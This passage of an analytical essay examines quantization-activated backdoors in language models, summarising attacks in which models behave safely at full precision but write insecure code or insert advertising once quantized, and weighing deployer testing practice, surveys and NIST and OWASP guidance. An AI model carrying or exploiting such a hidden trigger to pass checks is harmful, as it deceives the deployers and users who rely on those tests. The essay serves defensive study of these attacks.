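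*Constraint-Driven Model Optimization* (Shivkant, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) offers companies a general procedure for choosing among compression methods. The procedure starts from five constraints: available data, response time, memory, tolerable loss of accuracy and the budget for retraining. The paper also lists eight kinds of constraint that the procedure leaves out, including energy limits and data privacy, but neither list includes resistance to attack.

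They suggest that a deployer accept an accuracy loss of at most 0.5% for uses such as medical diagnosis and 2% for uses such as customer support, though companies that mainly need to cut costs may accept more. A deployer who applies such a limit could reject a backdoored model by accident. The table compares the full-precision and LLM.int8() scores of four models that Egashira and colleagues trained to write insecure code after quantization.

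| Attacked model | HumanEval (programming) | MMLU (general knowledge) | Secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 18.0 → 16.1 | 25.6 → 24.8 | 79.8% → 23.5% |
| StarCoder-3b | 23.6 → 19.8 | 24.9 → 25.7 | 82.6% → 2.8% |
| StarCoder-7b | 29.4 → 23.0 | 27.4 → 26.4 | 77.1% → 12.7% |
| Phi-2 | 48.7 → 43.6 | 53.8 → 51.1 | 98.0% → 18.5% |

If the limits are in percentage points, three of the four models lost more than the 2 points allowed on HumanEval. Only Phi-2 lost too much on MMLU. The StarCoder models score about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing, so that benchmark could hardly have shown any damage to them. A deployer who rejected the quantized models because they wrote worse programs would have avoided the backdoor without learning it existed.

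Other backdoors would pass even the strictest limit. After quantization, the Gemma-2B model that Yang and colleagues attacked scored no worse on MMLU but mentioned McDonald's in most of its answers. Shivkant and colleagues advise deployers to look beyond average accuracy at rare failures and the severity of errors, which would help if the tester thought to check for the right failure.

All of this is advice, and deployers may consider things it leaves out. Ignoring attackers when choosing a format may not be a mistake, since the experiments on backdoors give no simple ranking of formats by safety. A sensible deployer could choose a format for its memory, speed and accuracy, then test the quantized model for security. The first premise is worrying only if deployers skip that test.

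### Which version gets tested

A model's developer usually can't have tested the file that a user downloads from a hub, because someone else made that file later. But OpenAI and Moonshot have published scores for the same low-precision weights that people download. Neither fact shows what a company does between downloading a model and deploying it.

Researchers who study backdoors make opposite assumptions about whether organizations test a model's security after quantizing it. Dardini and colleagues describe an organization that tests the full-precision model, quantizes it and doesn't repeat the security tests. They present this as one way a process can fail, and say they don't assume that all military testing works like this. Pandey and Ye describe an organization that quantizes the model and then runs its backdoor detectors on the quantized version, a sequence they call realistic.

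The order matters because a quantization-activated backdoor is dormant in all of the first organization's tests and active in the second's. Neither paper includes data on how many organizations follow either order.

Pandey and Ye also write that real deployments "almost never serve full-precision models", by which they mean models with 32-bit weights. The statement is much less plausible for the 16-bit weights in which makers release most language models. Their stronger claim is that most studies of backdoor defenses test them only on 32-bit models. They cite just one earlier evaluation of existing defenses after quantization, which also found that the four defenses it covered worked less well.

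Some engineers already argue for testing again after compression, for reasons unrelated to security. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) compared six models that divide an image into regions. The best model at full size lost its lead after pruning, when its accuracy fell to 61.22%. The ranking changed again when the researchers considered response times and heat on real devices. The paper therefore recommends choosing again after compression and once more after running the candidates on the device.

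The same reasoning applies to security, because each step can also change a model's refusals or the safety of the code it writes. A team that follows this advice already runs the compressed model on the target device with a set of test inputs. Adding harmful requests or programming tasks to that set would take little extra work, although someone would still have to grade the answers.

The second premise is therefore plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how common the problem is. Researchers could find out by surveying deployers about which file they tested for security and which they now run.

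### How much the difference can matter

The third premise is only that the difference can matter. Quantizing Llama 3 8B roughly doubled the share of harmful requests it carried out, with no attacker involved. After quantization, the attacked StarCoder-3b went from writing mostly secure code to writing almost none. In 2025, Egashira and colleagues extended these attacks to the GGUF formats that Ollama and llama.cpp use, so widely used formats are also at risk.

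Safety drift and backdoors support different versions of the claim that security has been overlooked. Drift can occur whenever a model is quantized, even without an attacker, but it is often small and sometimes makes the model more cautious. A backdoor can do far more harm, but it requires an attacker and a victim who tests the model only before quantization.

Dardini and colleagues list four conditions for their attack to succeed: the organization tests the model at full precision, users quantize it afterward on their own hardware, the damage looks like an ordinary weakness of the model, and the usual quality scores stay acceptable. Their experiment casts doubt on the last condition, since quantization clearly lowered one attacked model's translation score. A deployer who compared translations before and after quantization might have rejected that model on quality alone.

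### What practitioners worry about

Surveys and interviews show that many people who build AI systems have paid little attention to attacks on the models themselves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organizations and concludes that most practitioners lacked the tools to protect machine-learning systems or detect and respond to attacks on them. A later study by Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness of security and privacy threats, partly because practitioners prioritized making their systems work.

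The largest of these surveys, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), covered 139 practitioners. About 82% reported knowing about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on machine learning. The researchers sorted the practitioners' answers about their most pressing security challenges into categories and counted 21 mentions of attacks on machine learning, 35 of other security problems, such as access control, and 52 of problems with data.

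Their experience may justify those priorities. Although 17.3% had seen someone get around one of their AI systems, only five people described an attack specific to machine learning. Two of those five described image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that they doubted were deliberate. Other participants described stolen computing power, botnets and data breaches. Half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was unlikely or very unlikely.

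The most common reason participants considered data poisoning irrelevant, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders couldn't reach the organization's training data. One participant's data, for example, came from clinical studies that the organization ran itself. That reason doesn't apply to a company that downloads a model from a hub, because strangers chose the training data and may have fine-tuned the model since.

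The survey probably overstates awareness. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for a tool that protects models from attack. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined to take part, saying they knew too little, had never come across the topic or didn't find it relevant to their work.

People who know more about security tend to worry more. Grosse and colleagues found that prior knowledge, mainly of attacks on machine learning, raised concern about individual attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that concern was linked to a background in security, but not significantly to a background in machine learning.

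That second result is weak because only 12 people took part. The probability of seeing such a strong link by chance was 3.5% for work experience in security and 5.6% for work experience in machine learning, just on either side of the usual 5% cutoff. The machine learning comparison included only two people without such experience.

These surveys support the general idea that practitioners put functionality first and know little about attacks on models. But none of them is about quantization, so they cannot show that practitioners knew about its risks and ignored them. The first two also predate llama.cpp, which appeared in March 2023 and helped make it common to run quantized language models at home.

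### What official guidance asks for

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, devotes a short section of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to quantized models. Citing the attack by Egashira and colleagues, it warns that widely used quantization methods can turn a model that seems harmless into a harmful one. It also says that researchers have studied the effects of quantization less thoroughly in generative models than in older kinds, and advises organizations to monitor quantized models' behavior continuously.

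The section also says that rounding errors make quantized models easier to fool with altered inputs. That is too general, since experiments on image classifiers have produced conflicting results.

Monitoring has the advantage of checking the quantized model, which is the version that runs, but it starts only after deployment and works best when the harm is easy to see. An operator would soon notice a chatbot that keeps mentioning McDonald's, but insecure code can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Monitoring is also harder on phones and other small devices, because the model's answers may never leave the device. NIST gives such devices as the main use of quantization.

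NIST's section does not tell organizations to repeat their security tests after quantizing a model. The taxonomy is not a set of rules, and NIST says it deliberately leaves open how organizations should make decisions about these risks.

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, publishes one for applications built on language models. Its entry on components from other suppliers, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, warns that attackers can exploit shared services that merge or convert models. The entry's example is an attack that the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated on Hugging Face's tool for converting models to the Safetensors format. That tool doesn't quantize models, and the entry never mentions quantization.

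Much of OWASP's advice would still help. OWASP tells companies to have testers attack a third-party model before choosing it, especially for the uses they plan, and warns that suppliers can fine-tune models to pass published benchmarks. Testers who attack the quantized file may find a quantization-activated backdoor. But a company that tests the full-precision original and quantizes it afterward will miss the backdoor despite following the advice.

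OWASP also recommends signatures and hashes, but a malicious supplier's full-precision model would pass those checks.

Governments have published broader advice. In April 2024, security agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance on running AI systems developed by others (CISA, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, 2024). In October 2025, Australia's cybersecurity agency and agencies from seven other countries released guidance on the AI supply chain (ASD ACSC, 2025). According to a summary by TechInformed, it recommends verified model versions, hashes and digital signatures, along with malware scans and software testing.

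NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand edition of the same guidance, tells readers to look for security advice about the specific technology they choose. Someone choosing a quantized model could find the warning in NIST's taxonomy but would have to look elsewhere for testing instructions.

*Quantization-Based LLM Poisoning*, an entry in Promptfoo's vulnerability database, advises deployers to evaluate the quantized version of a model before using it in production, and to include security tests as well as standard benchmarks. This is the clearest statement of the right practice in any of these documents. However, Promptfoo has a commercial interest in recommending such tests because it sells them, and no deployer has to follow the advice.

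The fourth premise therefore needs narrower wording. Official bodies have noticed the risk, and their general testing advice would cover it if deployers applied it to the final version. But neither NIST's section on quantized models nor OWASP's supply-chain entry specifies which version to test.

### Is neglect reasonable?

Researchers have studied the problem since at least 2021, when three papers demonstrated quantization-activated backdoors in image classifiers. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues called the security implications of quantizing language models "critically understudied", but cited four earlier papers on image classifiers. In 2025, Pandey and Ye described the attention to quantization and security as "growing but still limited".

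Authors have a reason to describe the subject of their new work as neglected. Egashira and colleagues were right that language models needed separate study, because these models can cause many more kinds of harm than image classifiers. Since then, researchers have published attacks on agents and adapters, as well as several defenses. What deployers do is now less studied than how the attacks work.

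#### Simpler attacks

Deployers could also reasonably spend their time defending against attacks that criminals already use. OWASP describes attackers who tricked developers into installing a malicious package alongside PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It also describes others who are thought to have exploited flaws in Ray, software for managing AI servers. The malicious GGUF files that Düzgün found in November 2026 relied on edited chat templates and a hidden Windows program. None of these attackers had to train a model to behave differently at two precisions.

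If victims never test their models, publishing a quantized file that misbehaves from the start is easier than hiding a backdoor from tests. A quantization-activated backdoor becomes worthwhile when victims carefully test the original model but not the quantized version. The most attractive targets may therefore be organizations with formal approval procedures, such as the military users that Dardini and colleagues consider. If more companies begin testing models at full precision, more of them will become worthwhile targets for this attack unless they also test after quantization.

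Even against people who never run tests, the attack has one advantage, because a well-known converter may unknowingly lend the model a good name.

#### The lack of known cases

Researchers built all the quantization-activated backdoors described above for their own experiments. If nobody has found one in real use, that is some evidence that attackers aren't using them, but its strength depends on how likely someone would have been to notice one.

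Suppose a deployer initially estimates a 50% chance that some public model contains such a backdoor. The lack of any report should lower that estimate to about 9% if people would have discovered the backdoor 90% of the time, but only to about 47% if they would have discovered it 10% of the time.

The chance of discovery is probably closer to the lower figure. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have found a backdoor in the weights. Users who get bad answers from a 4-bit model can easily blame the loss of precision. To identify the backdoor, someone would have to compare the 4-bit model with the full-precision version and then show that the difference was deliberate.

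Reporting of AI security incidents is also patchy. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a system for classifying these incidents, says practical standards for reporting and collecting them were still missing. Collections of incidents have grown since then. OWASP (2026) used one to check the latest edition of its list, published in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the collection held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify.

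Supply-chain risks fell from third to fourth on that list, but the drop is weak evidence that they have become less common, because practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for only a quarter. Incident counts can also understate a risk, as OWASP recognized with *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten based on incidents alone, but OWASP kept it first because it attributed the low count to companies' defenses. A low count for quantization-activated backdoors would be harder to explain that way, because few of the defenses against them are used outside the laboratory. It could mean that the attacks are rare or that nobody is looking for them.

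#### The cost of checking

The argument that deployers have more urgent problems is convincing when applied to time-consuming measures. Rebuilding every downloaded file exactly, or repairing every model in case it contains a backdoor, would take time away from patching software and controlling access to servers.

This argument is less convincing against repeating existing tests on the quantized version. A company that has already tested the original has the prompts and the grading system, so repeating the tests mostly takes computing time and a review of the results. The tests can also reveal weakened refusals, a lost chat template or a broken conversion. These problems occur without an attacker, so the tests could be worthwhile even if nobody uses a quantization-activated backdoor.
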